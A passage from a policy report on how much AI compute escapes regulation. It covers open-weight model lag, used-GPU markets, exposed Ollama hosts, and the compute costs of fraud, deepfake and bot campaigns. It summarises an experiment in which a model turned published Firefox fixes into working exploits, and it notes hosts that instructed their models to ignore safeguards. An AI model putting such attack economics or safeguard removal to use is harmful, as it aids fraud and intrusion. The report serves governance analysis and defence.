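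There are separate estimates for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind the frontier in October 2026, when the leading one was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. That summer, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts those two models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025. The lag was four or five months on short tasks that each test one skill. It was longer on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the models would do against a well-protected company.

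Open models may not be further behind in cybersecurity than in other areas. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar to a closed model from December 2025 overall and to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. That is a lag of about six months overall and four in cybersecurity, whereas Epoch's figures show a longer lag in cybersecurity. Testers' estimates differ by two or three months, so a policy that depends on the exact lag is poorly supported.

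Most machines outside the cloud lack the hardware to run these models. Kimi K3, which preceded K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At 4 bits each, its weights would take up 1.4 TB, enough to fill the memory of 44 of the largest gaming cards or more than two used servers with eight A100s each.

### The single-card lag

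In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500.

In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters, which fits on a gaming card at 4 bits. On three of the four Epoch measures behind this estimate, the earliest closed model to score at least as high was OpenAI's o1, which was then almost eight months old. On the fourth it was o3-mini, then six months old.

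That estimate is more than a year old, but the scores in Epoch's May 2026 analysis allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026, scored 144.9. It has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and its weights would take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3, so the small model was at least ten months behind.

Epoch's range for the small model's score is wide, from 141.0 to 151.4. The lag would be about 13 months at the bottom of that range and about three at the top. The score also comes from the version on Alibaba's servers, and a home user would lose a little quality by quantizing the model. If the lag has stayed between ten months and a year, a gaming card in December 2026 can do roughly what the best closed models did around the start of the year.

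| What is compared with the closed frontier | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model, general ability | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
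| Best model for one gaming card, general ability | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |
| A 35-billion-parameter model, general ability | February 2026 | At least 10 months | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores |

### Why benchmarks may flatter small models

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without making the model much better at anything else, by training it on test questions that have leaked onto the web or on many exercises of the same type. Both are harder when testers keep the questions private. In 2026, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

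Part of that difference may come from how people run private tests. To protect their questions, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the score. But the same pattern appears in two separate sets of tests, one public and one private, so hosting faults probably don't account for all of it.

Epoch warned in 2025 that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so models that run on a single card may lag by longer in practical work than Epoch estimated.

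imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to such work. The Belgian research centre took 64 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software engineering jobs. It gave them to three open-weight models on three sizes of machine, and to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 over the internet. All four worked through the same agent software.

| Model | Hardware | Tasks solved | Cost of the 64 tasks |
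|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | One H200 | 37.1% | $1.62 (rented) |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Four H200s | 41.9% | $7.19 (rented) |
| GLM-5.2 | Eight B200s | 63.3% | $71.23 (rented) |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's servers | 62.5% | $98 (Anthropic's charge) |

The test used a single data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory and ran the model at 8 bits. On a gaming card the same model would have to run at about 4 bits with less room for context, so it would probably solve slightly fewer tasks. imec also ran the model on a DGX Spark. With one user the Spark was almost three times slower than Anthropic's service, and it could not handle more than one or two users.

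V4-Flash, the model that people have run on used servers and workstations, solved only about three more tasks than the much smaller Qwen. With 64 tasks, chance could easily produce a difference that small, but not the gap of more than 20 points between V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. A buyer who moves from a gaming card to a used server may therefore gain little in programming ability, while moving to eight current chips makes a large difference.

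GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8, but the test left out Anthropic's newer Fable model, so "the frontier" here means a model slightly behind Fable. Solve rates also understate what a patient user can do. Someone who owns the machine can let it try the same task all night and keep an attempt that works, as long as a program can check the result.

The costs matter as much as the scores for the five cases. Anyone who can rent eight B200s gets frontier-level programming for about $1.11 per task. The home user and the buyer of the used server have weaker models, but they can get stronger ones by opening an account with a hosting company. A check at that company would apply to them when their capability increases most.

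### How much computing a harmful campaign needs

A model can do damage without being near the frontier. Prateek Puri of RAND, an American research organisation, asked in *Small models, big threats* (2026) how much computing several known kinds of abuse would take. Puri defines a small model as one with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Puri first looked at how fast models are shrinking, using scores for more than 5,000 open models on a public Hugging Face leaderboard. For each date, Puri took the models that beat a given average score on six benchmarks and noted the size that a quarter of them fell below. The size needed for a score of 35% dropped about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that this analysis has the same weakness as any other that relies on public benchmarks.

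The main part of the study reconstructs four campaigns from historical cases and estimates what it would take to produce the same volume of material with a small model:

- fraudulent emails inside a company, based on a 2015 case that cost the network equipment maker Ubiquiti more than $46 million, with 2,500 to 25,000 messages;
- political posts by automated accounts, based on about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum, with 50,000 to 100,000 posts;
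- fake nude images for blackmail, based on an app that users downloaded more than 95,000 times in a week, with 75,000 to 150,000 images;
- a live phone call in a cloned voice, where the software has one or two seconds to reply.

Puri ran text, image and speech models on a V100 and recorded how many operations and how much memory traffic each kind of output needed. Many details of a real campaign are unknown, such as the length of each message or the size of the model. Puri therefore used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from a plausible range. The middle 95% of the results gave a lower and an upper bound for each campaign. Puri then multiplied the upper bounds by ten to allow for work the simulation left out, such as background research on victims, and divided the lower bounds by ten to allow for more efficient software.

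Much of the resulting range is within the capacity of a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip. The combined capacity of ten V100s exceeds the upper bound for every campaign. Puri says a set of ten cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay.

The memory-bandwidth formula gives a similar answer for the political posts. At the top of Puri's range, 100,000 posts of 100 tokens come to 10 million tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, so a V100 can generate at most 60 tokens per second and would need about two days. Puri allows the campaign at least 15 days. Even with the tenfold margin, two V100s would be enough if they ran near their limit. The RTX 4090D gaming card reads its memory slightly faster than a V100, so the home user also has enough computing power for a campaign of this size.

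Puri says that most of the campaigns are easy to spread across several chips. A live call is probably an exception, since a single reply has to be ready within a second or two. But a caller needs only one fast machine per conversation, and the volume of text is tiny.

### What the simulation leaves open

The study measures how much computing a campaign needs but doesn't test whether a small model would succeed at running one. Puri says so, and cites other researchers' experiments as partial evidence. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models. In others, people could tell fake faces or synthetic speech from real ones only about 60% of the time. These experiments tested single messages, pictures or recordings, which are easier to produce convincingly than a two-week fraud that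 involves responding to suspicious employees.

The simulation also covers only producing text, images and sound. In the email case, Puri assumes that the attacker already controls the company accounts. The political campaign needs thousands of social media accounts that the platform hasn't closed, and every fraud needs a way to collect the money. Those steps may well cost more than the computing. If so, cheaper inference adds less to the danger than the simulation suggests, and a limit on computing would do little to reduce that danger.

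Historical cases also give each campaign a known size, but people or simple scripts carried out the originals, and an attacker with cheap AI might attempt something much larger. The models that Puri measured, such as Mistral 7B, are also old. Newer models are more capable for their size but often write long chains of reasoning before answering, so they could need more or less computing per message.

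None of the four campaigns involves a difficult technical task. They consist of producing the same kind of output many thousands of times, or of writing short replies in a conversation. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will also increasingly adopt open models for repetitive automation. imec's 37% on hard programming tasks is therefore weak evidence of how useful a small model would be for fraud.

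### Why a lower threshold would hit ordinary users

These campaigns fall below current thresholds, so a regulator might consider lowering them. The largest version of the political campaign takes about 6 × 10^17 operations, and the European threshold for training is nearly 17 million times higher.

Puri compared the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI and reports that each of the five needs more computing than any of the campaigns. The numbers in the study don't fully support that. Puri gives totals for the ordinary uses, and the rule of two operations per parameter per token gives comparable totals for the two text campaigns, before the tenfold margins:

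| Activity | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Training a recommendation system once | 1 million to 10 million |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Fraudulent emails (calculated from Puri's settings) | 1,000 to 750,000 |
| Political posts (calculated from Puri's settings) | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for 4 hours | 10,000 to 100,000 |
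| Filtering a 1,000-person organisation's email for 8 hours | 100 to 1,000 |
| Transcribing calls at a 20-person call centre for 8 hours | 10 to 100 |

By these figures, the email filter and the call centre use less computing than most versions of the campaigns. The filter's total is probably too low. Puri counts 800,000 tokens, but 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each would make 10 million. Correcting this raises the filter's total to about 10,000 trillion operations, the bottom of the range for the political posts.

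The conclusion for policy still holds, because the total number of operations can't be used to tell fraud from ordinary office work. A threshold low enough to catch the campaigns would also catch the protein research, the recommendation system and many self-driving cars. Nearly everyone it affected would be a legitimate user, because legitimate users are far more numerous and many of them run such workloads every day. A campaign could also stay under the limit by spreading its work over more weeks or more machines.

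Limits on computing may still help where the damage grows with the amount of computing used. Puri gives mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones as examples. A group that wants to analyse millions of camera feeds needs a lot of hardware for a long time, so it is easier to find than someone sending 25,000 emails.

### The cost of a working exploit

Cyberattacks on well-defended software need a much better model than fraud does. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users of its Firefox browser. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six recent releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

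The attacks took between 12 and 48 hours to develop, according to the Russian news report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). It adds that a similar attempt on Google's Chrome browser failed after Epoch spent about $100,000, and that Mozilla fixed the Firefox vulnerability in late October after Epoch reported it. A stronger model might succeed against Chrome, but the failure shows that the $1,000 figure for one browser isn't a general price for an attack.

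The hardware also differs from that of the fraud campaigns. imec needed eight B200s to run GLM-5.2, the previous version. The rental price in its test works out to about $42 per hour, so $1,000 buys almost 24 hours. An attacker who rents the machine therefore depends on a cloud or hosting company for about a day, and the bill would look like any small software firm's.

Someone with a used server could try to run such a model with offloading, but speed matters here, unlike in fraud, because the attack works only until users install the update. Firefox releases came about once a week during the experiment. On a machine ten times slower, the same work would take 5 to 20 days, so the update would often arrive before the attack was ready.

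### Whether defenders with more computing stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown respond to these worries by arguing that actors with more computing power keep stronger models and can defend with them. Better algorithms and cheaper chips bring a given capability to smaller machines, but they also let the largest developers do more with the hardware they have. Those developers will therefore usually reach a dangerous capability first, and can prepare for it before it spreads to used servers and gaming cards. On this view, some machines can safely stay beyond the reach of controls as long as the largest developers use their lead well.

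AISI interprets its own measurements similarly, describing the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. There is good evidence that defenders can use that time. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks on its own, only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

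Mozilla was among those using the model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that the situation changed within a few months, thanks to more capable models and better techniques for directing them. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* goes further and declares that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a fix.)

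The head start was short, though. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues consider it strong at the same kind of work. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits when open models look dangerous, but Epoch's experiment supports their assessment. CAISI had rated the earlier GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Two or three months later, GLM-5.3 could attack a browser that Mozilla had spent the spring strengthening.

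Firefox should be a favourable case for the defenders' argument, because Mozilla has a skilled security team, early access to a frontier model and a way to send updates to every user. Epoch's attacks succeeded anyway because they started from the fixes. Attackers can learn something about a flaw from its published fix and use that against any computer that hasn't installed the update. A stronger model helps Mozilla find more flaws, but every extra fix also gives attackers more to work from. The defenders keep their advantage only if updates reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws with an open model, and that depends more on how Mozilla releases software than on who has the most chips.

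Most organisations are worse placed. A company that runs old software and has no security team gains little from a frontier model in someone else's data centre. Puri notes that many firms lack the money and staff for defences that already exist. The lag helps them only if a supplier does the security work and delivers it automatically.

The argument is weakest for fraud and abuse. If a model with 7 billion parameters persuades people about as well as a much larger one, the larger model gives defenders little advantage. A bank or phone company might protect many people at once by using AI to detect cloned voices. But once a fake nude image of someone has reached their relatives, a better model elsewhere does not help that person. Puri similarly argues that designing a pathogen with AI may be much easier than making a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population.

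The argument doesn't apply to the state-backed group with a diverted cluster, because that group has more computing power than the hospitals, small firms and local governments it might attack. It can run the largest open-weight models at full speed, fine-tune them and keep many copies working at once.

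## Estimating how much hardware is out of view

Nobody keeps a register of used AI servers or of home computers that run language models, so estimates of how many there are have to rely on evidence collected for other purposes, such as resale listings, company accounts, customs data and internet scans. A regulator needs to know how many machines can run a useful model and have no compute provider supervising them. This evidence doesn't give that number directly, but it puts limits on some parts of it.

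### The resale market

Large cloud companies recover part of the cost of old equipment by selling it through IT asset disposition firms, which wipe, test and resell retired machines. Smaller cloud companies buy GPUs at a discount this way, according to Hashrate Index, which follows the market. Chips sold to these companies stay with a compute provider, so a customer check could still cover them.

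In July 2026 Compute Exchange, a company that helps customers find GPUs to rent, opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), a buyer submits a request, and the company finds a supplier and helps with shipping and the transaction. Requests have ranged from hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands. Requests that large come from firms with access to a data centre, so they are good evidence of demand for old chips but weak evidence about people who buy a single server.

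Some sellers use more public channels. In October 2026 the reseller Core 4 Solutions listed 300 racks of retired equipment on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The racks held 9,600 A100s and 4,200 server processors. Including the rest of the cluster, the price comes to about $6,200 per A100, or just under $50,000 for every eight. The listing doesn't confirm a sale, and a buyer could put the racks in another data centre or break them up into 1,200 eight-GPU lots.

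Loan terms keep some newer hardware off the resale market. CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, which rent out AI chips, have credit agreements that forbid them from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business (Cape Fear Advisors, *The Second Contract*, 2026). Those servers should therefore stay in known data centres while the loans last, although an insolvency could release many of them at once.

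In China, export controls have made old chips more valuable. Demand for used A100s and H100s surged after Beijing effectively banned purchases of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. Firms strip the old cards and rebuild them into custom inference systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, which relays a report by the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops that salvage parts from dead circuit boards and modify cards by hand. Once a shop has moved a chip to a new board, the manufacturer's record of the original server does little to help locate it.

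By June 2026, the price of an A100 server in China had risen from 200,000 to 600,000 yuan, and buyers were also adapting gaming cards for inference (James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). In December, resellers in Shenzhen had run out of servers with the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, and buyers who wanted immediate delivery had to take H200s, H100s or A100s. This comes from 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, a Taiwanese summary of South China Morning Post reporting.

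### Asking prices

Prices matter to an estimate because they determine whether an owner keeps, resells or scraps a chip, but they are very uncertain. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), a reseller's article from April, gives $2,800 to $4,500 for a used A100. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of a trading platform, shows $9,490 for the version with 80 GB of memory.

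| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Used A100, version not given | $2,800 to $4,500 | Standard Mobile Company |
| A100 as part of a complete cluster | About $6,200 | Calculated from the eBay listing |
| A100 with 80 GB | $9,490 | Stoa |
| H100 | $25,860 | Stoa |
| A100 server in China | 600,000 yuan | James |

Some of the spread in prices has ordinary causes. Nvidia also made an A100 with 40 GB, and Hashrate Index reports that refurbished H100s, which resellers have tested and may sell with a warranty, cost clearly more than untested ones. But all of these figures are asking prices or illustrations. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns that its own price data doesn't come from observed transactions and can't support conclusions about the whole market.

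The uncertainty also affects any estimate of quantity. Standard Mobile Company values the data-centre GPUs that upgrades displaced in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, but doesn't show how it arrived at the figure. If all of them were A100s, there would be 1.5 million chips at Standard Mobile's lowest price and about 440,000 at Stoa's price.

### Whether old chips keep their value

Investors have argued about the useful life of AI chips because it affects the profits of the companies that own them. A company that spreads the cost of a chip over six years reports higher profits at first than one that spreads it over three. The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate this cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

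*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports a reply from the research firm Alpine Macro, which says better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. The firm adds that inference often doesn't need the latest hardware, so a company can use more old chips instead, and that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old chips of its own design at full utilisation. It also expects China to keep buying whatever it can get.

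In *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy doubts that there are enough buyers for used chips, given how many chips Nvidia sells each year and that a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months. A used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and skilled staff, so the potential buyers are mostly the same companies that have chips to sell. Strong demand for old chips would keep rents high, but by December 2025 an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour, down from a peak above $8, and an A100 for $1.35.

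Kshirsagar's most important point is that when a data centre's power supply is fixed, old chips can earn more than their electricity costs and still be worth nothing to the operator, because they use power that better chips could use. If a new chip produces ten times as much output per kilowatt as an old one, an operator who keeps the old chips gives up nine-tenths of what the building could produce.

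H100 rents on one-year contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives one reason for the shortage. It estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing only 3.4-fold.

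The A100 was also in demand. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026, even though providers listed 13% more of them. It also calculates that generating a million tokens on a fully used chip with gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model with only 5.1 billion active parameters, cost $0.12 in rent on an A100, $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a newer B200. The A100 had no such cost advantage with a dense model. Ornn sells market data, and the exact ratio between its A100 and H100 costs is unreliable because the two figures come from different test setups.

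The shortage may be easing. Some AI start-ups have begun to resell rented computing time they don't need, as multi-year rents fall (Faisal 2026, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*). The hourly rent for a B300 in America fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, according to 方.

So far, the rents Kshirsagar used as a test have supported the other side. The argument about electricity still holds, but only for operators who can get new chips to replace the old ones, and in 2026 many could not.

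The two forecasts have opposite consequences for an inference control. If old chips keep their value, cloud and hosting companies will go on running them, and a rule for compute providers can cover the people who use them. If the value collapses, investors will lose money, and owners will scrap the chips or sell them cheaply. More chips will then end up with small buyers whom no provider supervises, which will make the hardware harder to regulate.

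### Chips that a data centre no longer wants

Few retired chips are broken. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts their physical life at seven to nine years and cites replacement records from Delta, an American research supercomputer whose operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. At the A100 rate, 97% of a batch would still work after eight years. The records cover only six replacements. They also come from a professionally run building, so cards rebuilt by a repair shop probably fail more often.

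Cloud companies retired Nvidia's K80, P100 and V100 after seven to nine years. Software support ends at about the same age. In August 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its GPUs. Owners can keep using an older version of CUDA, but new models and programs may need extra work before they run on it.

A small user has different costs from a data centre. A V100 draws up to about 300 watts, so running it for four hours a day uses at most about 1.2 kilowatt-hours, which costs 18 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip is worthless to a data centre because the same power could run a better chip for waiting customers, but a small user has no such customers, so this hardly matters to them. Low utilisation also matters less, since someone who needs a model for an hour a day can leave the chip idle the rest of the time.

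Kshirsagar's point about infrastructure still applies to whole servers. A server with eight A100s can draw about 6.5 kilowatts, more than three ordinary American household circuits can supply, and its fans are very loud. Discarded servers therefore suit a workshop, a university department or a small hosting firm better than a bedroom. Many A100s are modules that fit only into a special board, but others are ordinary expansion cards that fit into a desktop computer. Single cards can be used almost anywhere, although they are designed to be cooled by a server's fans.

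The memory shortage of 2026 makes large models more expensive for small users to run. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for DDR5 system memory to reach about five times the previous year's level in early 2026, which raises the cost of any machine that depends on offloading. The shortage has also raised the resale value of old gaming cards (Peachey, 2026, *Your old GPU could be worth more than you think*), so owners have more reason to sell cards they would otherwise have left unused.

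### Subtracting known machines from total sales

In principle, an analyst could estimate the hidden stock by subtraction:

hardware out of view = chips sold − chips scrapped − chips that known operators hold

Company accounts give a rough figure for the first term. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a database that Epoch AI built from financial reports and analysts' estimates. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so several older chips count as one.

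The subtraction fails because the result is small compared with the errors. Suppose private owners held 100,000 used servers with eight A100s each. An A100 does a little less than a third of an H100's arithmetic per second, so the 800,000 chips would equal about 250,000 H100s, or 1.7% of the total. A 10% error in the total would be about six times as large, so a regulator could miss all of these servers without finding a discrepancy in the accounts.

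The unit is also a poor measure of old chips. An A100 with 80 GB reads its memory about 60% as fast as an H100, so it falls less far behind in generating text for one user than in arithmetic. When serving many agents at once, new systems can have a larger advantage than they do in arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that includes memory and communication between chips. By this measure, capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic capacity (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

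Trade and procurement records help estimate how much hardware is in particular places or held by particular buyers. Using import data, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Such data can locate a shipment when it crosses a border, but they miss sales within a country, which require no customs form.

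Chinese public tenders can reveal very small purchases. C4ADS's *AI Chip Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract for four A100s that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded to a supplier outside Nvidia's authorised network. Unlike market statistics, the record identifies the buyer, the supplier and the chips, but private buyers don't publish tenders.

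The evidence is too thin to support a single number, so a range is better. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s was smuggled to China through 2025. No comparable estimate exists for used servers in small firms and homes. The figures for AI chips also leave out gaming cards. Ma cites Yardeni Research on networks that pool idle GPUs in homes, offices and universities, but Yardeni could not establish how many GPUs these networks connect.

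### A scan of exposed machines

The best direct count of machines running open-weight models comes from *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research group SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet. They looked for Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but if the owner changes one setting, anyone on the internet can reach it, often without a password.

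Over 293 days the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. Most hosts appeared only briefly, and about 36% appeared only once. But 13%, or roughly 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of all observations. For an official estimating how many exposed machines offer a steady service, 23,000 is a better starting point than 175,000.

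The models were mostly small. The most common size, found on 26% of hosts, was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Formats with 4 bits per weight made up 72% of the quantizations in the scan, and 16-bit formats made up 19%. At 4 bits, the weights of a model of the most common size need only 4 to 7 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming card or in a computer with no graphics card. The scan identified the models but not the chips, so a host with a small model could be an old laptop or a powerful server.

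Nearly half of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. At least 201 gave the model standard instructions to ignore its safeguards. The researchers could read only the instructions that appeared in a host's replies, so the real number is probably higher.

Where the hosts appear to be depends on how their networks are classified. By network type, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, and the researchers could not classify 19%. By type of infrastructure, large cloud companies had 32% of the same hosts, and telecom and residential networks had another 32%. Much of the remainder was with smaller hosting firms or among the 16% of hosts that the researchers could not assign to an infrastructure group.

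About a third of the hosts, some 56,000, were therefore in the data centres of large cloud companies. Those companies bill the customer and can switch the machine off, so a control can reach these machines even if they are badly secured. A home machine is much harder to deal with, because no security team or internet provider has a contract that covers what runs on it.

Exposure also means that a machine's user may not be its owner. An attacker can send work to an open host for free while the owner pays for the electricity, so a shop's sales record would lead investigators to the victim instead of the attacker.

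The scan cannot be scaled up to a count of hidden machines. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Researchers could use repeated scans in a similar way to account for exposed hosts that were off during some of them. But the method only works if every member of the population has some chance of being caught, and a scan cannot find a computer with Ollama's default settings, so anyone who wants to hide can keep those settings. The study also omits people who use other software.

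The total could even overcount the machines it does cover, because home internet addresses often change and one computer may appear as several hosts over ten months. The 175,108 hosts are evidence that many people run open-weight models outside the large AI services, and the 23,000 persistent hosts are evidence that a good number do so continuously. Neither figure estimates how much hardware is out of view.

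### What one used server can produce

The number of machines matters less if each produces little. The used Dell server with two gaming cards generated up to 68 tokens per second when it handled several requests together. Over a full day that is

68 × 86,400 ≈ 5.9 million tokens

At that rate, the largest version of Puri's political campaign would take less than two days.

The used server's output is tiny compared with that of modern equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can produce about 400,000 tokens per second, or 35 billion a day, running a trillion-parameter model. Matching one rack would take about 5,900 of the used servers. Eight of the rack's chips, the number in a typical server, would produce about 44,000 tokens per second, 650 times the used server's output. The real gap is larger because the rack runs a bigger model than the used server does.

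Agents use far more tokens than people who chat. Epoch AI calculates from reports about large technology companies that the average Meta employee used around a million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Counting only output tokens, the used server could support six people at Meta's average rate, or one Apple engineer using 5 million tokens a day.

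Output is only part of the work, however. Epoch AI assumes that an agent reads about 25 tokens for each one it writes, because it goes back over files, search results and its own earlier steps. A million output tokens then come with 25 million input tokens. If the machine has kept 80% of those from earlier steps, it must process 5 million new ones. At the speed that Wang and colleagues estimated for KTransformers, 320 tokens per second, this takes 4.3 hours, and writing the answers takes another 4.1. The server could then support just under three people instead of six. If it had to read everything again each time, it couldn't keep up with one. (The reading speed is for a larger model than the one on the Dell, which might do better.)

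SemiAnalysis notes that long agent runs also fill the fast memory on the chip, so operators must move part of the key-value cache to system memory or disk. Even modern chips slow down sharply with long prompts. Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips falls from 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens to 500 million with prompts of 128,000. An old server with little spare memory has the same problem and fewer ways to work around it.

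### Whether longer reasoning shrinks the blind spot

If models need ever more computing for each task, small machines might stop mattering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes a version of this argument. When a developer improves a model through training, the developer pays once, and everyone who downloads the weights gets the improvement for free. When the improvement comes from longer reasoning, each user has to pay for the extra computing on every task. Open-weight models then become less useful and their spread less dangerous.

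Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training, so a hundredfold increase in inference would be worth about 25 times as much training. If a task normally takes 10,000 tokens, the used server can do almost 590 such tasks a day. With 100 times as much reasoning, each task takes a million tokens, and the server can do about six a day.

This greatly reduces what the machine can do in bulk, but its owner can still attempt a hard task. As Ord points out, users can adjust the amount of reasoning to the problem, using a thousand times the usual amount on one question and nothing extra on the rest. The owner of a used server can do this too, and has enough computing power to get a single good answer by next week, but not to run 500 capable agents at once.

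However, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. One reason is that small models are improving, which directly helps people who own old machines.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, helps explain how both arguments can be right. Zhu assembled about 21,000 published prices for 3,208 models and used benchmark scores to adjust them for quality. The adjusted price per token fell by about half each year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to cancel out the saving. The exact rate of decline is uncertain, since excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes it considerably.

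Which effect matters more depends on the harm a control is meant to prevent. Fraud and fake images require roughly the same ability from year to year. As small models improve and need less compute, more old machines can run one that is good enough, so the blind spot grows. Against well-equipped defenders, attackers need more ability as the frontier advances. If the frontier depends on long reasoning across many chips, owners of small machines fall further behind, and the blind spot shrinks.

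### Known, estimated and unknown quantities

| Quantity | Status | Best available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed Ollama hosts over 293 days | Known | 175,108, about 23,000 of them persistent (SentinelLABS) |
| Exposed hosts with large cloud companies | Known, subject to classification | 32% (SentinelLABS) |
| Failure rate of A100s in a well-run data centre | Known from a small sample | 0.36% replaced per year (Zeoli) |
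| Daily output of one used server | Calculated from one reported test | Up to 5.9 million tokens |
| World stock of AI chips, January 2026 | Estimated | Over 15 million H100 equivalents (The Decoder) |
| Price of a used A100 | Estimated from asking prices | $2,800 to $9,490 |
| Value of data-centre GPUs displaced by upgrades, 2025–2026 | Estimated by a reseller, method not given | $4.2 billion (Standard Mobile Company) |
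| Used data-centre chips sold each year, and the share that small buyers get | Unknown | None |
| Computers running models behind a firewall or offline | Unknown | None |
| Gaming cards in regular use for language models | Unknown | None |
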